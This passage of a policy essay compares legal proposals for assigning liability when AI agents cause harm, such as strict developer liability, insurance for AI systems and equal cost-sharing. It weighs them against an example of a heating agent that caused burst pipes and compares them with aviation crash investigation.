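Legal scholars disagree about who should answer for an AI system as an owner answers for a dog. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI systems as risky agents without intentions, and would hold the people and companies that use them to objective standards of care. In the heating case, a court could ask whether a human caretaker would have been careless to turn off the heating in a hard frost, without needing to know why the agent turned it off.

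Gabriel Weil proposes holding developers of advanced AI strictly liable, as the law already does for activities such as blasting. He would add punitive damages when an accident shows that the same system could have caused a disaster too large for anyone to compensate. His proposal would suit the Hugging Face attack, in which 700 hacking agents did less damage than they might have. It is a poorer fit for the burst pipes, since the developer may have supplied a good model.

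Others have proposed making the AI system itself legally liable. A customer who won a judgment against a system with no money would collect nothing unless the law also required the system to carry insurance.

Hu and colleagues' responsibility rule requires calculating each party's share from its causal contribution. All these proposals avoid that calculation by specifying which party should bear the risk when nobody can measure the contributions.

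### Objections to liability without a known cause

The most obvious objection is unfairness. The engineers estimated a 75% chance that the operator's framework worked correctly, yet the operator may have to pay the whole €18,000. If several companies are liable and one is bankrupt, the customer can collect everything from the others, so the richest company may pay for a mistake that was mostly someone else's.

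German critics of the new rules have raised similar concerns. The Bundesrat (2026), which represents the state governments, opened its comments on the German bill with the costs to manufacturers, especially component makers. The industry federation BDI (*Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts wird kritisch gesehen*, 2026) welcomes Germany's decision not to add stricter rules of its own but criticises the extension of product liability to software.

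The usual reply is that a company can spread a cost that would ruin one person. If the operator has 50,000 customers and two such floods a year, its bill is €36,000, or 72 cents per customer. The operator also chose the model and the skill, and it can ask their suppliers for better records or a share of the cost. This reply is convincing for a large operator, but much less so for a two-person firm that could close after its first serious accident.

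Companies may also lose interest in finding the real cause if they share liability equally. Suppose the law split the €36,000 equally among the operator, the skill author and the model provider because nobody could tell which was at fault. A fix that cost €20,000 a year and prevented every flood would be worth making. But whichever company made it would save only its own €12,000, so none of them would do it alone. They could share the cost, but they would first have to agree on which part needed fixing.

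This objection applies mainly to rules that divide the bill. An operator that bears the whole bill saves €36,000 by paying for the fix, so it has a good reason to find out what went wrong. But the fault may be inside a model that it can't inspect or change. It may then only be able to switch providers or add a safeguard such as the minimum temperature, which would prevent the floods without explaining them.

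Liability can also affect what companies record. Under a negligence rule, a detailed log may be the best evidence against the company that kept it. The EU's presumptions give companies a reason to keep logs, because a defendant with good records has a better chance of rebutting the presumptions. But a company that expects to lose anyway may prefer to pay quickly and keep the details confidential, so other operators that use the same skill would learn nothing. Nguyen and colleagues cite related research suggesting that relying heavily on sanctions can discourage developers from taking up accountability voluntarily, whereas rewards encourage it.

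Aviation separates finding the cause of a crash from deciding who pays for the harm. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and publishes their probable causes, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Victims can sue without waiting for the Board to agree on a cause. AI agents have no equivalent system, so a lawsuit may be the only formal investigation their victims get.
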